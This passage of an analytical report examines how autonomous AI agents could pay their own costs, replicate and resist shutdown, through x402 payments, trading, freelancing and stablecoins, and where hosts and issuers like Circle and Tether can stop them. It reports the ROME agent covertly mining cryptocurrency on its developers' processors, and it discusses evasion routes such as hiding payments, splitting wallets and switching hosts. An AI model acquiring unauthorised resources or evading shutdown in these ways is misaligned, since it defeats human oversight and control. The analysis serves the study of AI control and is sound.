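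The developers in both experiments could still shut down their agents, by unplugging tee_hee_he or using Spore.fun's kill switch. Spore.fun's agents did reproduce, but through a routine that the developers had written and on servers that the developers' own company supplied. That is far from a model finding new servers on its own, which is still out of reach according to the survey.

Nevertheless, Spore.fun is known as the example of an agent that nobody can stop. Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* (2026) calls it "near-maximally sovereign" and states that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents after deployment. This contradicts their 2025 case study, which describes the kill switch and treats the agents' independence as provisional. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites the case study for the claim that such agents run "with no human able to reach in and stop them".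 The case study is the better evidence because it draws on interviews with the people who had the switch.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong ask who can intervene decisively when something has to stop, and go through the layers on which a sealed agent depends. The owners of cables carry data without looking at it, and internet providers route encrypted traffic that they can't read. The validators of a blockchain process any valid transaction. The owner of a rented server can't see what runs in the enclave, and the chip's manufacturer designed it so that even the manufacturer can't look inside. The agent makes the decisions, but it is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. Each of these parties has a reasonable excuse for not answering for the layer above. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" rather than merely spreading out through the layers.

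As an account of blame, this is persuasive. A person who loses money to a sealed agent may find that everybody involved can truthfully deny knowing what it was doing. (Whether a court can hold any of them liable anyway is a question that Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, has put to judges.)

It is weaker as an account of power, because it assumes that a machine no one can see inside is also one no one can turn off. The host of a sealed agent can't read its memory but can still cut its electricity. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, found the same limit in a different design. He built a small neural network whose weights are derived mathematically from its private key, so that Solana's nodes reject any substitute, and ran it on a test network for 2.36 days. He accepts that whoever operates the single host could still halt or seize it.

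Hu and Rong could reply that a host doesn't know which of its thousands of sealed machines belongs to the harmful agent. Spore.fun's agents could be found anyway, because they announced themselves on X and paid their rent from public wallets. An agent that hid its payments and had no public account would be much harder to find.

They could also point out that a marketplace of many hosts lets an agent move. This is the stronger reply, but it depends on whether the agent can replace its layers. If an agent needs five parties and each independently has a 2 percent chance of cutting it off in any month, its chance of lasting a year is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 percent, compared with 78 percent if it needs only one. Adding layers makes the agent easier to stop, as long as it needs all of them. But if it can switch between two hosts, both must refuse it in the same month, and the chance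 of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. Spore.fun had one host and one main audience, on X, so it was the kind of agent that needs all its layers.

An agent that moves to another machine must also move its key. A key that exists in only one enclave is lost with the machine. Letting several enclaves recover the key avoids this, but some system must then decide which of them may have it, and the people who run that system can also refuse to release it.

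In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, speculative fiction written as a technical standard, Hu and Fangting (2026) claim that an agent on a blockchain can't die and "can only go bankrupt", after which anybody can revive it with a deposit. That fits a smart contract, whose code stays on the ledger, but not 13 of Spore.fun's 14 agents. Their programs ran on rented servers and have shut down, and a deposit to one of their old wallets would not restart the server. Hu and Fangting are more convincing about who would still have control if somebody built an agent that no host could stop. They expect websites to delist its tokens, stablecoin issuers to freeze its balances, and data suppliers to refuse it service.

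## x402 and the agent that pays its own running costs

Spore.fun's agents rented their servers with money from selling their own tokens, which worked only while speculators were buying. An agent with steadier income could last longer if it could spend that income on computing power. People who earn cryptocurrency usually take it to an exchange before paying their bills, and regulated exchanges verify their customers' identities. An agent could skip that step if its customers paid it in a currency its suppliers accepted.

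x402 is the most widely used system for this. It is a protocol, a shared set of rules for software, that adds a payment to an ordinary web request. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, has since taken it over, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

### One purchase, step by step

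Web servers answer requests with numeric codes, such as 404 when a page doesn't exist. Code 402, "Payment Required", lay dormant until x402 gave it a use. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a report for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, describes a sequence that goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's program requests something from a server, such as a market price or an answer from a language model.
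2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization for that payment and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

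Step 4 is possible because the USDC contract lets a token owner sign an authorization that someone else submits, so an agent can pay in USDC without owning any ether for fees. The facilitator can't alter the amount or the recipient, but it can decline to submit the payment. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one facilitator submitted 64 percent of the x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026.

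A server that delivers as soon as it verifies the buyer's signature may go unpaid, because the buyer could spend the balance elsewhere before the facilitator submits the payment. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, reviewed developers' bug reports from 75 software projects and found failures in this gap between verification and settlement. Projects typically fixed them by withholding the service until the payment had settled.

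Card fees are high relative to very small payments. The payment company Stripe's standard American rate is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, so a seller would pay about 30 cents in fees on a 5-cent purchase. Ling and colleagues' figures imply a network fee of about a quarter of a cent per x402 payment. x402's advantage shrinks if the agent buys in bulk, since the card fee on a single $24 purchase is about $1, or 4 percent. Allen and colleagues accept that low fees make cryptocurrency promising for agents, but they want its supporters to measure the benefit against ordinary payment systems, not just show that the payments work.

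The other advantage of x402 is that a payment needs only a key, while a card belongs to a person or a company. But an agent can pay this way only where a seller accepts it. Coinbase's catalogue of services that take x402 listed 25,163 offers on Base in June 2026. Ling and colleagues traced these to only 811 receiving addresses, because two companies had generated more than three quarters of the listings from templates. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the offers, only 474 replied with a working request for payment.

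An agent needs a supplier to run its language model and another to rent it a server. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names two model suppliers that accept cryptocurrency, OpenRouter (which tee_hee_he used) and AI/ML API, and mentions "emerging" cloud services that do the same. But a customer who prepays in USDC normally still has an account, which the supplier can close, and some suppliers ask for more than an email address. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has asked organizations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models from their own software. Data is easier to buy without an account. The analytics company Dune lets agents pay for each query without registering, through a rival to x402 from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo.

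### When an agent breaks even

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, at least covers its costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue, and E[R] is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The costs, in order, are for running the model, paid tools and data, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

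The condition marks the second of four levels of independence:

1. At level 1, a person supplies the accounts, the computing power and the money. Stopping the program or cancelling its credentials ends the agent.
2. At level 2, the agent controls its own money and breaks even, but it still runs on a particular host or through an account tied to somebody's identity. Shutting down the host stops it, however rich it is.
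3. At level 3, the agent can rent new servers and start copies of itself, including its keys and memory, faster than others can take the copies down.
4. At level 4, it can also change its own strategies and code when platforms or markets change.

Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal as a partial example of a self-sovereign agent, but it belongs at level 1 because Ayrey held the key. Spore.fun's founding agent reached something like level 2 while its token sold. It never reached level 3 because its child agents ran on the same company's servers as it did.

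How much an agent must earn depends mostly on its model. Qu and colleagues cite the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported that its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, an agent that runs nonstop needs about $24 a day. Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of $0.265 each. The agent would therefore need about 91 payments of that size a day, or about one every 16 minutes.

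An agent can go broke even if its expected revenue exceeds its running costs. Suppose it spends $24 a day and has a 10 percent chance each day of earning $300, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue is $30 a day. If it starts with $100, it can pay for four days, and the chance that it earns nothing in those four days is 0.9^4, or 66 percent. With $500 it can pay for 20 days, and the chance of earning nothing in that time falls to 12 percent. A cap on an agent's holdings would limit these reserves, and therefore how long the agent could survive without revenue.

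A large enough gift makes income unnecessary for years. Andreessen's $50,000 would have kept an agent that costs a dollar an hour running for 5.7 years with no customers. An agent that strangers have made rich may need only a host that will take its money, so the break-even condition matters for agents that start poor.

Level 3 requires more than breaking even. If a new copy costs K dollars to start and the agent's daily surplus is s, it can afford a copy every K/s days. An agent that only covers its costs can't afford one. With a surplus of $5 a day and a starting cost of $100, an agent can make a copy every 20 days, and if hosts close each copy's account within 10 days on average, the agent and its copies die out. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race between copying and takedowns. Hosts easily win against an agent that barely breaks even, but a large gift removes this financial limit.

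The paper also describes how a developer might profit from the copies. In the version it calls taxation, each copy has its own wallet and, once the balance passes a threshold, sends part of the surplus to a wallet shared with the developer. If the copy sent the entire surplus, the rule would cap its holdings, but for the developer's profit rather than for safety. The cap would last only as long as the copy followed the rule, and level 4 agents can rewrite their own code.

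### Who is actually paying

The average of $0.265 is misleading because a few larger payments account for most of the money. In June 2026 the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 100 million x402 transactions on Base and found that payments above $1 made up 95 percent of the value, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. If there were 99 payments of one cent and one of $20, the average would be only 21 cents, but the $20 payment would make up 95 percent of the total. An agent that sold queries at one cent would need 2,400 sales a day to cover its $24.

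Other counts give other averages:

| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average | Payments needed for $24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.265 | 91 |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.323 | 75 |
| Visa | Since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.137 | 176 |
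| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.64 million | $639,049 | $0.055 | 438 |

The total value of x402 payments can vary enormously depending on what counts as one. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the same technical form as an x402 payment on five blockchains in August 2026, for a total of $2.6 billion. Nearly all of that went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Bitquery estimated that payments by AI agents added up to roughly the price of a used car.

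Many of the payments never left the payer's own group of wallets. Ling and colleagues studied payments on Base by tracing where wallets got their funds and where the receipts went. In 21 percent of payments, the payer paid itself or the money went round a provably closed loop. Another 64 percent stayed within a cluster of wallets linked by common funding or suspiciously similar addresses. Only 15 percent reached somebody outside any cluster they could identify.

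In the largest cluster, an operator put $10,000 into the system and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received $415,765 and sent 98 percent of it back to the original funder. The total exceeded the $10,000 put in because the same dollars circulated repeatedly. Facilitators paid the network fees, so inflating the payment count cost the operator almost nothing.

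Ling and colleagues accept that some of this may be genuine, because a company that holds wallets for many customers might fund them from one account and leave much the same pattern on the ledger. They therefore put independent trade between $187,861, which demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue, and $20.3 million, which they couldn't show to be manufactured. Spread over 280 days, the lower figure would have paid for 28 agents at $24 a day, and the upper one for about 3,000.

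Most sellers earned much less than an agent needs to cover its running costs. Of the 811 catalogued addresses, 624 had ever received a payment. Their median lifetime revenue was $3.96, which would cover just under four hours of running costs at a dollar an hour. Only 97 had earned $100. In the month that Jin and colleagues examined, there were five sellers for every buyer, and the average seller took in $7.58.

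Most of the buyers were not agents, either. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then estimated the agents' share with two tests. The loose test counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, and gave 7.5 percent. The strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or purchases from more than one seller, and gave 0.6 percent.

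The weak point is the assumption that agents pay varied prices. Hodge reasons that an agent shops around, while a script pays one service the same price repeatedly. He admits that many real agents may have only one job and would therefore look like scripts. TRM Labs sells compliance tools, and the report ends by recommending more compliance, so the company has a reason to exaggerate agents' activity. That makes its low figures fairly credible.

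Hodge estimates, apparently using the strict test, that agents move about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. If agents sold only to one another and every dollar were revenue, that would support about 7 to 15 of them at $720 a month each. An agent that relies on x402 for its income needs to sell to humans or to scripts they run.

### Alpha Arena: trading for a living

Trading needs no customers. In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade cryptocurrency without human input for 17 days, as Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reported. In the contest, called Alpha Arena, the models all received the same prompts and traded on Hyperliquid, a decentralized exchange for perpetual futures, which let traders bet on a price rising or falling, with borrowed money if they choose.

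ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. The last column subtracts the $408 that 17 days of running would cost at a dollar an hour.

| Model | Final balance | Change | Profit or loss after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% | +$1,823 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +4.9% | +$81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% | −$4,609 |
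| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% | −$4,963 |
| Grok | $4,208 | −57.9% | −$6,200 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% | −$6,282 |

Accounts of the losses differ slightly. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63 percent. By ForkLog's figures, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

Seventeen days is too short to separate skill from luck, especially with bets like these. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025) reported DeepSeek up 46 percent part-way through the contest, but it finished up only 5 percent. Grok 4.20, then unreleased, won a second round that ended in early December. It made a profit in all four of the round's competitions, with an average gain of 12 percent, according to ForkLog (2025). Qwen3 Max, which had won the autumn round, had only $5,953 left of its new $10,000 when Aigazine's *GROK-4.20 dominates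 AI trading with 12.11% returns* listed the balances shortly afterwards. Aigazine is a weak source, but its figures fit the obvious explanation that Qwen's earlier win was luck.

The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and some may trade better. They will also face other traders who use the same models, so a better model doesn't guarantee a better return. Even a good trader needs starting capital, which Nof1 supplied.

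### Freelance work

Doing jobs for people is the most promising legitimate source of income for agents, and the evidence on it has changed quickly. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that agents struggled to earn a living, citing a 2.5 percent success rate on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, together worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good.

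By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

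Whether an agent can cover its costs at a 41 percent success rate depends on what the jobs pay and what each attempt costs. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If an attempt with Fable 5.2 costs the same and clients pay only for acceptable work, the average project, worth about $583, would bring in 0.413 × $583, or $241, per attempt on average, for a profit of $91. At July's success rate, it would have brought in $92 and lost $58. But a few expensive projects raise the average, and the median project was worth only $200. On a job of that size, an attempt would bring in $83 on average and lose $67.

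A well-run agent would choose jobs it expects to profit from, but models judge such work poorly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, which it scored about right. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9 percent of projects, but human evaluators had accepted 6.3 percent. An agent that overestimated its own chances nearly threefold would accept a lot of unprofitable work and spend more on failures and retries.

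The index also leaves out part of a freelancer's job. Qu and colleagues describe it as showing agents completing projects on the freelance site Upwork, but the projects were taken from Upwork, not completed there. Researchers gave the agents the briefs, and no client had to find an agent, trust it or pay it. A site that pays freelancers through a bank will want to know whose account it is, so a person has to be involved again.

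Qu and colleagues rely on a LinkedIn post for their example of an agent that did earn money. The post's author wrote that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that is accurate, the agent earned about $29 a day, just above the $24 needed by an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run. The money came through a platform that could have stopped paying at any time.

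### ROME: income nobody granted

An agent can also meet the break-even condition by using resources that somebody else pays for. During training, Alibaba's ROME agent opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without being told to, using processors its developers had set aside for the training.

Mining means performing calculations that a blockchain network rewards with new coins. It suits software unusually well because a miner needs no customers, only a computer and an address to receive the coins. Mining on rented general-purpose processors usually loses money because the rent exceeds the value of the coins. Criminals have long avoided the rent by installing mining programs on other people's machines, where every coin is profit.

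ROME did not have to cover C_inf or C_cloud, because Alibaba was paying for both. This is a cheaper route to self-funding than any honest one, and a spending limit wouldn't affect it, since the agent spends nothing from a wallet. The incident is weak evidence that ROME was trying to become rich or independent, but it does show that training can produce money-making behaviour nobody asked for.

Security alerts led ROME's developers to the unusual traffic, which was on servers and a network they controlled. A company that rents thousands of machines to strangers is less likely to notice mining, because it isn't unusual for customers to mine on processors they have paid for.

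### Hosts and model suppliers as a chokepoint

An agent needs a host to run on, so at level 2 the host ultimately decides whether it keeps running. The question for level 3 is whether an agent removed by one host can open an account with another by itself.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. It divided the process into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies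 that would keep running. The institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found much higher success rates on the institute's self-replication tests, with two models above 60 percent. The tasks were simplified versions of the early steps, including passing the identity checks that financial services require before a customer can pay for computing power. The institute cautioned that a real agent would have to complete several such steps in a row unnoticed, and judged that current systems couldn't.

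That requirement reduces the odds considerably. If an agent has a 60 percent chance at each of five steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. Over 20 full attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 80 percent. But a failed identity check leaves a record at the company that ran it, so an agent that tried 20 times would be easier to notice than one that tried once. Both sets of results also come from models that are now old. The systems of late 2026 would surely score higher on the technical steps, but their chances with identity checks depend more on how strict the checks are.

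Qu and colleagues doubt that hosts can prevent self-sovereign agents. An agent can spread itself over several companies and countries, so they argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They are probably right when a determined developer sets up the accounts in advance. But they underestimate hosts when an agent has to expand on its own, since each new host is another company that can ask for a document.

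They recommend watching for unusual patterns in how software rents servers, adding costs or delays to fully automated purchases, and checking for a human at sensitive points. A host can learn little from the payments themselves. Hodge points out that agents' payments are so small that they avoid nearly every alarm based on value, and so frequent that they set off nearly every alarm based on the number of payments, so controls made for human customers either miss them or flag everything.

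But a host can close an account over an unpaid bill, a victim's complaint or a breach of its terms of service, even if it doesn't know that the customer is an AI.

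## Circle and Tether: issuers that can freeze a wallet's stablecoins

When a host closes an agent's account, the agent's money stays on the ledger, and whoever has the key can still spend it. If the money is in a dollar stablecoin, though, the issuer can usually freeze it. Circle can freeze USDC and Tether can freeze USDT at any address, including one whose key exists only inside an enclave.

### How a freeze works

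Ethereum itself keeps track of ether, but a stablecoin is a smart contract with its own table of addresses and balances. To pay someone 50 USDC, an agent asks this contract to subtract 50 from one entry and add 50 to another, and the contract can refuse. A freeze goes like this:

1. The issuer sends the contract a transaction that names an address. The contract accepts such instructions only from the issuer's own keys.
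2. The contract adds the address to a list that anybody can read.
3. The next time the agent tries to pay, its signature is valid and the nodes run the contract as usual. The contract finds the sender on the list and cancels the transfer, so the balance stays where it is.

An x402 payment from a frozen wallet also fails, because the facilitator submits it to the same contract. The agent's key can still move everything else at the address, such as ether.

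EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) describes a typical case. On 9 November 2026 Tether added five addresses to its list of frozen addresses in a single Ethereum block, and the largest held about 13.25 million USDT. Each blockchain has its own copy of the contract and its own list, so an issuer must freeze a holder separately on Ethereum and on Tron, another network popular for USDT.

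A frozen address can still receive USDT, according to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and blockchain finance. Circle's contract blocks USDC payments both to and from a frozen address, so a freeze also stops gifts, which a spending limit can't do. The freeze only fixes the USDC balance of that one address at its level when the freeze took effect.

### When each company acts

Circle's terms let it freeze USDC at "Blocked Addresses", according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a study of who can intervene in blockchain systems. Circle has usually waited for a legal demand before doing so. Frances writes in *Circle Unfreezes One Blacklisted Crypto Wallet Following Backlash* that Circle's decisions tend to follow sealed court proceedings that take months.

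Some users want Circle to freeze funds faster. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026, after a hack of Drift, a trading platform on Solana, a marketer for the network swapped $45,000 of USDC for USDT to reward Tether's behaviour and punish Circle's. Hardly anyone else seems to have done the same. USDC's supply on Solana fell slightly the next day, to about $8.1 billion, compared with $3 billion of USDT.

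Tether acts on less formal requests. It follows the US Treasury's sanctions list as company policy and says it works with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. In April 2026 it froze more than $344 million at two addresses on information from American officials, the day before the Treasury publicly identified the addresses as belonging to Iran's central bank. Tether says that by the end of October it had frozen about $1.6 billion for the US Justice Department, the Secret Service and the FBI. That is less than a quarter of its stated total, so it froze most of the money for other agencies or on its own initiative.

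On 29 October 2026, hackers whom the FBI has linked to North Korea stole funds from the exchange Binance. Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. Tether is the only source for that timing and uses it to advertise USDT as a poor vehicle for crime, but the freezes themselves are on the public ledger. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) puts the two companies' total at about $2.4 billion, which implies that Circle froze roughly $0.9 billion. Circle can therefore freeze funds within hours when a theft is large and obvious.

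CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reported that in November a court in Abu Dhabi's financial centre ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep the stolen tokens frozen, with a further hearing due on 1 December. *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department has asked for permanent forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC, which would make the government the owner. That is more than the first counts of frozen USDC, so either Circle froze more in the weeks after the hack or those counts were too low.

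### Destroying and reissuing tokens

Tether can also destroy the USDT at a frozen address and issue the same number of new tokens to somebody else. If it destroys a million stolen USDT and issues a million to the victim, the number of tokens in circulation and the dollars behind them stay the same. Tether says it has returned about 1.2 billion USDT this way to owners and law enforcement. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of freezes on Ethereum, notes that Tether sometimes does the same for customers who have accidentally sent tokens to an address that nobody controls.

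Wu and colleagues list this destroy function only for USDT. Frozen USDC stays at its address, so Circle has to compensate a victim some other way, such as paying dollars from its reserves.

Tether permanently destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal for people whose money Tether has frozen.

### Totals to date

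The published counts cover different periods and networks. Traders Union's *Tether freezes $515 million in USDT and blacklists 371 wallets* gives a count for 2025, and the others are from sources already named.

| Source | What it covers | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CeFi vs. DeFi* | Ethereum, to 2021 | 449 addresses | 8 addresses |
| Wu and colleagues | Ethereum, to August 2025 | about $1.41 billion | about $108 million |
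| Frances | To March 2026 | over 2,500 addresses, about $1.6 billion | about 372 addresses, about $110 million |
| Traders Union | Ethereum and Tron, 2025 only | 4,163 addresses, $1.26 billion | not given |
| EMM Legal | 12 months, to about mid-2026 | 4,858 addresses, over $2.24 billion | not given |
| The Paypers | Tether's own total, after the Binance hack | over $7 billion | not given |
| Thompson | USDC from the Binance hack only | not applicable | over $1.1 billion |

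Frances's figure for Tether must be incomplete, since Tether listed more addresses than that in 2025 alone. It most likely omits Tron, which accounted for 329 of the 371 addresses in the batch that Traders Union describes. Nobody outside Tether seems to have published a count that matches Tether's own figure of $7 billion.

Tether still freezes far more than Circle, even relative to the supply of each coin. Wu and colleagues put the supply on Ethereum at about $99 billion of USDT and $48 billion of USDC in February 2026. Measured against those supplies, Tether had frozen about 1.4 percent by August 2025 and Circle about 0.2 percent. The Binance case has narrowed the difference, because the USDC that the Justice Department wants is ten times everything Circle had frozen up to March.

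### What the GENIUS Act requires

Until now, Circle and Tether have been able to freeze coins mostly because they chose to build that ability. The *GENIUS Act* (2025), the first comprehensive U.S. federal law on stablecoins, allows an authorized issuer to issue coins only if it "has the technological capability to comply, and will comply" with any lawful order. Such an order is a final and valid requirement under federal law, from a court or an authorized federal agency, to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of an issuer's coins. It must describe the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be subject to review or appeal.

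This definition works well for agents because the order is addressed to the issuer and has to identify an account, but not its owner. A court can't give orders to an agent, but it could order Circle to freeze the agent's address without deciding who or what controls it.

Because a lawful order can require burning, an issuer also needs a way to destroy tokens in other people's wallets. If Circle's contract still lacks a function like Tether's, Circle will have to add one or persuade regulators that it can comply by other means.

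A separate clause requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. Mondaq's *The GENIUS Act And Financial Crimes Compliance* says the freezing power must cover tokens in self-custody and holders who have no relationship with the issuer. Almost every agent's wallet fits that description.

The Act applies indirectly to Tether, which is based in El Salvador. American exchanges and similar firms may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. A foreign issuer could ignore an American order, but it would lose access to American exchanges.

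Regulators are still working on the details. On 10 April 2026, the U.S. Treasury published its proposal on money laundering and sanctions, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). It distinguishes the primary market, where an issuer sells coins to its own customers and buys them back, from the secondary market, where everyone else transfers them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, the duty to freeze would apply to both. The Treasury would let issuers choose the technical method, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

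The law firm Sidley points out, however, that issuers would not have to monitor the secondary market or report suspicious transactions there. An agent that pays its suppliers in USDC operates entirely in that market. Circle would need the ability to freeze the agent's USDC but would have no duty to look for the agent, so someone else would have to notice it first.

The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), and some restrictions on foreign coins start the same day. From 18 July 2028, exchanges may not deal in any stablecoin that doesn't comply. The OCC, the federal bank regulator, issued its final rule on reserves and licensing in October 2026 but left sanctions and money laundering to the Treasury. *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (Keely, 2026) reports that the Treasury's rule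 had reached the White House for final approval by 19 November. As proposed, the rule would take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so issuers will probably have the statutory duty without the detailed rule for most of 2027.

EU sanctions regulations require everyone under EU jurisdiction to freeze the funds of listed people. The EU's stablecoin law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023, mainly covers authorization, reserves and redemption, and does not appear to require issuers to build in a freeze as explicitly as American law does.

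### What a freeze reaches in a $10,000 wallet

Suppose an agent has a plain-key account with $6,000 in USDC, $3,000 in ether and $1,000 in a memecoin. Circle adds the address to its list. The agent can no longer spend the $6,000, which is 60 percent of its wealth, but it can still spend the ether and sell the memecoin. (Some tokens let their creator freeze them too, but most memecoins that people trade have given up that power, because buyers avoid coins that the creator can lock.)

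An agent that costs $24 a day to run could pay for 125 days with the ether alone, so a freeze wouldn't quickly shut it down. The agent would need suppliers that accept ether, or would have to convert some to a stablecoin at a new address that Circle could also freeze. If the agent held all $10,000 in USDC at the one address, it couldn't pay for anything after the freeze.

The control is stronger in practice than this suggests because agents have good reasons to hold stablecoins. Their bills are in dollars. An agent that spends $24 a day can run for 20 days on $480 in USDC. If it holds the same sum in ether and the price falls by 10 percent, it loses two of those days. Memecoins can fall much further, as GOAT did when it lost 99 percent of its value. USDC also lets an agent pay without owning ether for fees, and most x402 sellers ask for it. Circle describes USDC as the main asset for transfers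 and x402 payments in its Agent Wallets.

Widely accepted alternatives are also hard to find. Wu and colleagues estimate that USDC and USDT make up more than 80 percent of all stablecoins by value. Some smaller stablecoins have no company behind them and rely on collateral locked in smart contracts, but fewer sellers accept them.

Stablecoins also work without a human account owner, which Allen and colleagues count as an advantage of cryptocurrency payments in general. But an agent that holds stablecoins gives up the protection from interference that bitcoin or ether would offer. For an agent that breaks no law, this is probably worthwhile, because a freeze is unlikely and ether's price is certain to swing.

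### What the issuer must know first

An issuer freezes specific addresses, not everything their owner holds. If the agent above divides its $6,000 in USDC equally among four addresses and investigators have linked only one to it, a freeze reaches $1,500, or 15 percent of the agent's wealth. Firms such as Chainalysis specialise in tracing addresses to their owners, which takes time.

During that time the holder can exchange the stablecoins for something else. Wu and colleagues found that at least 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses they studied were already empty when the freeze took effect. If the stablecoins moved into a trading pool, the issuer could freeze the pool's address, but *CeFi vs. DeFi* notes that this would affect all the pool's users, including those whose money was clean.

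The issuer also needs grounds to act, usually theft, fraud or sanctions, and a court order must rest on some law. Being rich isn't illegal, so an agent that honestly earned $10 million in USDC would give Circle no ordinary reason to freeze it. A government could change that by passing a law that limits what agents may own, and the GENIUS Act would then help to enforce it. Enforcement would be crude, though, because to leave an agent with 500 of its 6,000 USDT, Tether would have to freeze the address, destroy all 6,000 and issue 500 to a new address.

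### Freezes that hit the wrong people

On 23 March 2026, Circle froze 16 wallets in connection with a sealed US civil case. The wallets belonged to exchanges, casinos and foreign-exchange businesses, and blockchain investigator ZachXBT found no apparent link between them. He said a basic look at the ledger showed they were working business wallets, and he called the freeze request "riddled with errors". Circle's chief executive declined to discuss the case. According to Frances, Circle unfroze one wallet within days, without saying which or why.

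Daodu reports that some of the wallets Tether and Circle froze after the Binance hack did not belong to the hackers, and warns that issuers could freeze an ordinary address if stolen money passes through it. An agent is more exposed to this than most people because it may take thousands of small payments from strangers, and nobody checks where they come from before they arrive.

Freezes are rarely reversed, but the reason is unclear. EMM Legal reports that Tether has removed only 3.6 percent of the addresses it ever blacklisted. In 2021 the figure on Ethereum was 8 out of 449, or 1.8 percent. Perhaps Tether seldom makes mistakes, or perhaps the owners of wrongly frozen wallets give up. EMM Legal sells help with challenging freezes, so it has an interest in the second explanation. But outsiders recognised Circle's mistake with the 16 wallets only because those wallets were busy, so mistakes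 involving less active wallets may go unnoticed.

### Whether an agent's wallet has been frozen

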